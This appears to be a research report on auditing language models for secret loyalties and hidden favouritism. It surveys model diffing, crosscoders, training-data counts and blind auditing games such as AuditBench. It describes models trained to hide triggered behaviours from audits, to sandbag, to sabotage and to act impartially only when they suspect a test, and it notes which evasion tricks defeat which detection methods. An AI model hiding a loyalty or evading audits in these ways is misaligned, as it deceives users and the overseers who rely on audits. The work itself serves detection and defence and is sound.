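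The method also identifies the subject of the training, which may not be the party the model favours. If a developer fine-tuned a model to answer an insurer's customers, the insurer's name would probably turn up even if the model gave balanced advice. An auditor should treat such a name as a possible beneficiary and test it with name swaps.

### Hiding the trace

Someone who trains a loyalty into a model can also train the model to hide it. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) gave a small Qwen model behaviours, including a negative view of one person, that appeared only in response to a trigger. They then compared three ways of finding these behaviours without knowing the trigger.

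The first method was Minder and colleagues' activity difference. Diff Mining runs both models on ordinary text and lists the tokens to which the fine-tuned model most often assigns a higher probability than the original does. The third method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the directions in which each layer's output changed most, and translates those directions into tokens. The auditor does not have to supply text that brings out the behaviour, because the change is in the weights whether or not the trigger is present.

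Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the basic versions. The researchers then penalised the model during training for differing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the revealing words far down the lists from both Diff Mining and the activity difference, but hardly affected the best version of the weight comparison. Across the basic and penalised versions, that comparison put a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases. Other tricks, such as reordering the model's internal units, defeated the weight comparison but not the other two methods.

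The training in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* included a similar penalty, which kept the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations close to the original model's. The activity difference and Diff Mining might therefore miss secret loyalties trained this way, so an auditor should compare weights as well.

The 11 out of 12 result overstates what an auditor without a suspect could achieve, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor would have to notice the right word in long lists from many layers, and some of the words would be misleading. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One version of the weight comparison ranked the trigger just as highly in these models, because it had detected the phrase's frequency in training, not a hidden behaviour.

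### Features that only one model has

This subtraction doesn't work for two models from different developers, because their internal numbers don't correspond. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead learned a shared dictionary for both models. Each dictionary entry is a feature, a pattern of activity that tends to appear when the text involves a particular theme, such as hiking trails or Hong Kong's political status.

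1. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B the same web pages and chats, and recorded 100 million matching pairs of activity from their middle layers.
2. They trained a dictionary of 131,072 features to reconstruct both models' activity, with only about 200 features active at a time.
3. They reserved about 5% of the features for Llama and 5% for Qwen. The dictionary could use Qwen's features only to reconstruct Qwen's activity, so they had a reason to capture what Llama lacked.
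4. Claude read the passages that activated each feature most strongly, described what they had in common and flagged features that seemed related to harmful content.
5. The researchers strengthened or weakened selected features while the model answered questions, which is called steering.

One of Qwen's exclusive features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, but it produced something like propaganda when the researchers strengthened this feature and answered more truthfully when they weakened it. Narrower features covered Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and the accusation that China traps poor countries in debt. When the researchers strengthened one of these and asked "What's on your mind?", Qwen began repeating the party's position on that subject. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which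 turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of superiority. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the researchers found another Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model.

Interpreting these features required steering. Claude's description of the main Qwen feature mentioned human rights, dissent and the persecution of activists, so an auditor who read only the description might have thought Qwen was especially sympathetic to dissidents.

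To check that the features really belonged to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate translation between the two models' activity. They carried each feature across, steered both models with it, and had Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5:

exclusivity score = 6 − similarity

All the political features scored 5, the maximum. The two main ones also had strong effects across 30 questions in their own model and almost none in the other. But features for hiking trails and for the phrase "building material" also scored 5, and a feature for hiking trails is no reason to suspect Llama of favouritism. A high score means that a feature doesn't translate well between the two models, which can happen because they represent the same subject differently.

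Most of the exclusive features were false leads of this sort. Each model had 6,553 of them, and Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's. The great majority of the flagged features concerned subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content, although the two models refused such requests in similar ways. Often the other model had a nearly identical feature. The researchers highlighted five political features with clear effects, fewer than 1% of the 602 flagged. The true error rate is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the real differences between Llama and Qwen. In simulated data where the researchers had such a list, reserving features for each model found more of the real differences but usually produced more false ones.

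The method can also miss features. When the researchers trained the dictionary three times from different random starting points, they found the main Communist Party feature every time, but the features for Taiwan, Hong Kong, Chinese lending and American exceptionalism each appeared in only two of the three runs. The researchers also expected political features because of earlier research, so the search was not fully blind. A feature that controlled GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text is better evidence that the method can find surprises, because they had not expected it.

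An auditor looking for favouritism would need to change the fourth step. A feature that makes a model speak warmly of one insurer has nothing to do with violence or hacking, so Claude would probably not have flagged it. The auditor could look for features that concern a named entity, steer with each one, and check whether the model's answers then favour that entity. But a small insurer may not have its own feature, because 131,072 entries have to cover everything in both models.

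### Counting names in the training data

If the developer shares the training data, the auditor can count how often each name appears and compare that count with how often the model recommends the name. This improves on using Google searches to measure fame, because the count comes from the text the model was trained on.

Mentions of an entity are hard to count accurately because names are ambiguous and text often doesn't use the full name. "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal, and a passage about the team may call it "the Bills" or just "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labels every mention of more than 7 million entities in the English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own links, software that matches names to entities, and software that works out what words like "they" refer to. In a test on 1,000 entities, this method found more correct passages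 than a name search for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of search. At least 97% of the passages it returned were correct. Adding nicknames to an ordinary name search made the results worse, and in one version only 27% of the passages were correct.

The labelling took five days on eight powerful processors, and the labelled text was about 0.09% as long as the training text of the open model OLMo 2. At that rate, the same processors would need about 15 years to label all of OLMo 2's training text. A developer could afford enough processors to do it faster, but an outside auditor would probably have to label a sample.

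Gottesman and colleagues also found that a model's ability to answer a question about two entities depended most on how many passages mentioned both. Auditors can likewise measure fame within a market by counting joint mentions. Counting only the passages that mention both Adidas and padel, for example, would leave out Adidas's fame for shoes and clothes.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose a name because it appears often in their training data. The researchers trained small models from scratch and repeatedly asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears 211.5 million times in the training text they drew on, and Brazil 67.3 million times. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country mentioned more often, but with enough examples of the task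 they learned to choose the correct one. The early preference became much weaker when the researchers selected text that mentioned every country about equally often, so frequency was at least part of the cause.

The preference for common names faded during training but did not disappear completely. The small models remained more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name. The largest OLMo 2 model went through a similar phase early in training, choosing frequent names even on most questions that asked for the smaller country, film or university. Chan and colleagues could not retrain models of that size on altered text, so the evidence for the OLMo 2 model is only a correlation. The tests also used questions of fact rather than requests for recommendations. If frequency has only a modest effect on the finished model's recommendations too, a brand recommended more often than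 its mentions predict may have benefited from some other part of training without anyone intending it.

### A preference without examples

Parikh traced such a case through three sets of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes a copy of each model after every stage of training. Training on ordinary text produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate sample answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to train the model to produce the kind marked as better. Reinforcement learning comes last and rewards the model for good answers of its own.

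At each stage, Parikh gave the model a list containing a market leader, such as Nike, and the brand most commercial models pick, such as Brooks. The table shows how strongly the models preferred the second brand to the market leader, averaged over 26 kinds of product and service. 50% means no preference.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Change at preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
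| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

Parikh found little sign that the preference data favoured brands like Brooks, which would have been the obvious explanation for the models' choices. Parikh searched OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice on these 26 subjects. In those pairs, the better answer named the market leader five times and the brand that models pick only three times. In the supervised fine-tuning data, the market leaders were ahead by 43 to 8. From these counts, an auditor would have expected the models to move towards Nike, if they moved at all.

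The same shift occurred outside shopping. When OLMo 3 7B was asked to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% in the base model to 67% after preference optimisation, while the probability of ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The model seems to have learned to favour less obvious answers in general, including when it chooses brands.

This preference may come from the models that judge which answers are better. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu's data, and preference optimisation moved Tulu towards the brands GPT-4o favours by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. A similar test on the OLMo models found no clear effect. It treated Qwen 3 32B as the teacher because that model wrote many of the preferred answers. The judge's preference is therefore a plausible explanation, supported by results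 from one set of models.

The stage at which the preference arose is also less certain for one model, OLMo 3 7B. Its probabilities shifted at preference optimisation, but its answers didn't change much until reinforcement learning.

Searching training data can therefore find a suspicious cause, but finding nothing doesn't rule out favouritism. Parikh's search could have missed indirect associations, and the cat-loving model shows that a preference can pass through data that never mentions the thing preferred. The auditor also needs to know which models wrote or rated the training data, and to test whether those models share the preference.

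Data searches work better when someone has installed a loyalty using explicit examples. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated how concerning they were. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it raised more false alarms as they became rarer. Those examples stood out because they encouraged extreme acts such as political violence. A conversation that recommends a particular insurer looks normal on its own, so the auditor would have to notice that the same insurer was recommended repeatedly. The planted examples might also be much rarer than 3%. The paper cites earlier work in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour during a model's initial training. If an insurer already had 20,000 ordinary mentions, 250 extra documents that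 each mentioned it once would raise the count by about 1%.

### Separating the possible causes

If an auditor has established that a model favours an insurer, the cause could be the insurer's fame, a judge model's bias, a commercial arrangement or a secret loyalty. The best way to distinguish the first two from the others is to change the suspected cause and repeat the training.

| Possible cause | Where the tilt should first appear | Most useful evidence |
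|---|---|---|
| Fame | Base model | The tilt shrinks in a small model trained on text with fewer mentions of the insurer |
| A judge model's taste | After preference optimisation | The tilt disappears when the developer repeats that stage with a different judge |
| Commercial design | Any training stage, the system prompt or the search results | A contract, policy or instruction that covers the insurer |
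| Deliberate secret installation | Any training stage | Examples that favour the insurer, with records of who added them and why |

The stage at which a tilt appears is only a clue to its cause. Somebody could have put a tilt into the base model by planting web pages for the developer to collect, and an employee could have altered the ratings used in preference optimisation. Repeating a stage of training is also expensive for a large model, and usually only the developer can do it.

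A model's behaviour can show that its favouritism is unlikely to be an accident. If it recommends the insurer only after a user types a certain meaningless string, the insurer's fame is a very poor explanation. But most favouritism is less distinctive, and behaviour alone can't show what anyone intended. Two developers could train identical models on identical data, using the same judge, which happens to be biased towards the insurer. One developer might have chosen the judge because it was cheap, while at the other, an engineer who owns shares in the insurer chose it for its bias. The two models would have the same weights, so no test of either could distinguish the accident from the secret loyalty. The evidence would have to come from emails, payments, records of changes to the data or the people involved.

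Commercial design and secret loyalty can also produce identical models. If the insurer paid for its placement, the two cases differ in whether the developer disclosed the arrangement.

Even proof that somebody planted examples would not show that the insurer was responsible. An employee might have done it without the insurer's knowledge, or a rival might have planted them for an auditor to find.

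## Do auditors find a beneficiary that was planted on purpose?

When an audit of a commercial model finds no favouritism, nobody can check whether the model is even-handed or the audit missed something. Researchers therefore train a hidden behaviour into a test model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often they find it.

The share of planted beneficiaries that auditors find determines how much a clean audit should lower suspicion. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden beneficiary, and uses a method that never flags a model without one. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the method finds 90% of planted beneficiaries, but only to about 8% if it finds 20%.

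### Blind auditing games

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an influential early test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring used to train it and to keep this goal secret. Three of four teams of human auditors found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Nobody gained from the hidden goal, so the experiment did not test whether auditors can identify a beneficiary.

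People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can restart it as often as needed. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. In one run, an agent's interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, the model told it to pack bottled water.

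Tools for inspecting the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to winning, but outside auditors of commercial models rarely have either. The success rates may also be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later game in which researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two innocent versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to review its reports. The researcher classified all five models correctly.

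The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they got lost among thousands of others when it combined the results. Favouritism in a few answers could be missed in the same way, so auditors should read the most suspicious answers as well as the averages. This task was easier than finding an unknown beneficiary, because the auditor knew which company to check and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide.

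An auditor can also wrongly accuse a model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors two models that deliberately underperformed on some tests and three that didn't. The other three had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly accusing all three of the others. In a further 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they got two right. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but commercial models also have many harmless oddities, and an auditor searching thousands of names will find some of them.

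### Comparing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, with four versions per behaviour. Two of the behaviours favour a particular party outside the conversation. The "Secret Loyalty" models subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The "Contextual Optimism" models give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally.

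The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It knew that each model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. At the end of each investigation it could submit up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if a separate model judged that one of them captured the behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, which made 896 investigations per set. The table shows its success rates with some of these sets.

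| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of answers with prewritten openings | 51.6% |
| Chat and reports from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a change to the model's activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

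The three best tools need only black-box access, though it must allow more than chat. The auditor can have the model continue a document instead of replying as an assistant (text completion), write the user's side of a conversation, or continue an answer whose opening words the auditor has supplied. These techniques helped only when another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write each prompt itself, it succeeded about as often as with chat alone.

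Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. No tool raised the success rate on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and most lowered it.

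White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but did not help on the hardest. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports a similar limit for a method that compares a model's weights with the original's. The method did much better than earlier ones on models trained on documents, but hardly improved on the baseline on models trained on conversations. An auditor of a commercial model won't know which kind of training to expect.

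### Did the agent name the beneficiary?

Sheshadri and colleagues told the scoring judge to reject vague observations, so an agent that reported only a bias in foreign policy should have failed on the Secret Loyalty models. But an agent had ten guesses, so it could name several countries and succeed if one was right, even though the wrong names would be false accusations in a real audit.

The overall rates probably overstate how well chat reveals the loyalty to Russia, because they include behaviours such as flattery, which appear in nearly every conversation. In their summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues list Secret Loyalty among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out at all.

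The agent did much better at finding the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. It rarely found this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. But when it had the models write batches of user messages, some of the simulated users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. So an auditor can find a beneficiary without a list of suspects. The method worked because the models had learned to associate the behaviour with Anthropic users, and it might fail if the beneficiary seldom appeared in the training examples.

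An auditor may also miss a beneficiary because the researchers didn't plant it firmly enough. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 smaller AuditBench models built on Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed, and the Secret Loyalty model failed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviours more often than the original Llama did, but that is a weaker requirement. Before blaming an auditor for missing a loyalty, researchers should check that someone who knows about it can reliably get the model to show it.

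Success rates also depend on what counts as an answer. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) pressed AuditBench models to disclose hidden goals, then showed an AI auditor three answers. The auditor identified at least the topic of the behaviour 38% of the time. An auditor that knew the topic was geopolitics would know where to look, but not which country benefits.

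### Why useful tools don't always help

The agent can fail to use good evidence that a tool produces. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and measured it by checking each tool's output separately from the agent's investigation.

One cause is that the agent neglects the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never tried it. Another is that the tool distracts the agent. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's reports put about a third as many questions to the model as agents with chat alone. As a result, they more often found the models that agree with users' mistakes (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17), but less often found the models with a strong concern for animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

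The agent can also see the right evidence and misinterpret it. Petri's reports described one model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery. An agent looking for a beneficiary could similarly see a model defend Russian policy several times and report that the model dislikes criticising governments. To test this explanation, the agent would have to ask the same questions about other countries.

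### How many prompts does rare favouritism take?

When Prasanna and colleagues collected answers to general chat prompts, about one in 10,000 of the Contextual Optimism model's answers showed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. By comparison, more than 80% of the flattering model's answers contained flattery.

If a behaviour appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is:

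chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If favouritism appears in one of every 10,000 answers to relevant prompts, an auditor needs about 30,000 such answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After 10,000 answers, the chance is only 63%. Auditors need many more answers if they use ordinary prompts. For example, if the favouritism affects one insurance question in 10,000, and one ordinary prompt in 100 is about insurance, an auditor needs about 3 million ordinary prompts for the same 95% chance.

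An auditor can't identify the pattern from one example, because a single glowing review of an Anthropic researcher's work looks like politeness or deserved praise. The auditor needs about 63,000 answers to see the behaviour three times, and must still notice what those three answers have in common.

Favouritism is even harder to detect in recommendations, because an even-handed model makes them too. In the earlier example, the model recommended one insurer to everyone who had just moved house. That trigger came up in one question in 1,000, and an auditor who already suspected the insurer needed about 80,000 answers. If the trigger came up in one question in 10,000, the auditor would need about 8 million.

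Finding the situation that triggers the favouritism is far more efficient than waiting for it to come up. Once the AuditBench agent began posing as an Anthropic researcher, it could produce the behaviour on demand.

### Too many names and conditions

An auditor can try to find the trigger by testing many conditions, such as the user's job, the country under discussion or the language of the prompt. If there are 10,000 possible beneficiaries and 1,000 conditions, swapping every name into prompts for every condition and sampling each combination 20 times would take 200 million answers.

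Counting the names that a model produces on its own takes far fewer answers, because any beneficiary can come up in the same set. With 20 answers for each of the 1,000 conditions, the auditor needs only 20,000. But the favouritism might require two conditions at once, such as a user who works for a bank and asks about Poland. Testing all 499,500 pairs of conditions would take about 10 million answers, and testing all combinations of three would take about 3.3 billion. The trigger could also be a phrase that appears on no list of conditions.

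Auditors looking for a secret loyalty therefore have a strong reason to return to a list of suspects. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that such loyalties give defenders a starting point because they serve specific actors. An auditor could rank suspects by opportunity and motive. People have the opportunity if they can change a model's training data, weights or ratings, or if they could bribe, command or hack someone who can. Motive depends on what the model does. For example, a state might want to influence a model that advises diplomats, and an executive might want to influence one used inside their company.

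Cutting the list of suspects from 10,000 to 50 reduces the number of answers needed to test every name under all 1,000 conditions from 200 million to 1 million. Testing those 50 names under every pair of conditions would still take about 500 million answers, so a shortlist makes the search smaller but not complete. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, black-box audits that found nothing without the beneficiary's name still detected little when given it.

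An engineer might make the model favour a relative's company, or a cause that no auditor would connect with the engineer. The auditor should therefore reserve some of the budget for testing names outside the list of suspected beneficiaries and for asking questions the model can answer freely.

Kane and colleagues' method might remove the need to guess the conditions. They train a copy of the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small share of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden situation tends to learn it faster than one that doesn't. With 10% to 20% of the numbers allowed to change, the method distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed their check from the original Qwen.

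An auditor with 50 suspects could train 50 copies of the model, each to favour one suspect, and see which copy learned fastest. Kane and colleagues did not test this. One of their seven models favoured Anthropic's researchers, but their examples for that model praised everyday proposals excessively and did not involve Anthropic. A model might also learn to praise a famous company quickly because it already describes that company favourably. The auditor would need to repeat the training on other models and with companies of similar fame.

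### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

Test models are easier to audit than the most capable models available. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by further training on a narrow subject, which can leave an unusually clear trace in the model's internal activity. AuditBench's agent also knew there was something to find, so it kept looking, whereas an auditor of a commercial model may reasonably stop after finding nothing. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, and Prasanna and colleagues cite evidence that models voice this suspicion more often as reinforcement learning proceeds. A loyal model might therefore behave impartially only during the audit.

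Test models are also harder to audit than real ones in other ways. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, and Taylor and colleagues designed theirs to fool auditors, whereas nobody is trying to hide favouritism that comes from fame or from a judge model's taste. Taylor and colleagues also point out that because they trained their models directly to underperform, auditors could not catch the models planning it in their written reasoning. A frontier model that reasons about whom to favour might reveal its favouritism there, unless it also reasons about how to avoid detection.

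The auditors' tools are also improving. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help using their tools. A frontier developer can also give its auditors earlier versions of the model and records of its training.

A well-behaved model can be easier to audit too. In the sabotage game, the innocent versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so two of the three saboteurs did not stand out in the average scores. Treutlein and colleagues say all three would have been trivial to spot if the innocent versions had behaved as well as the released model. Likewise, a favoured name should stand out more in a model whose other recommendations are stable.

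There is some direct evidence that a method developed on planted behaviours can work on natural ones. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it get angry with users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained copies of the model on examples of each behaviour, with only 5% of the adjustable numbers free to change. The copy trained on false claims reached 64% of the level reached with all of them free, while the copies trained on the other two behaviours reached 0%. Nobody had planted the false claims, but the researchers knew which behaviour to test for.
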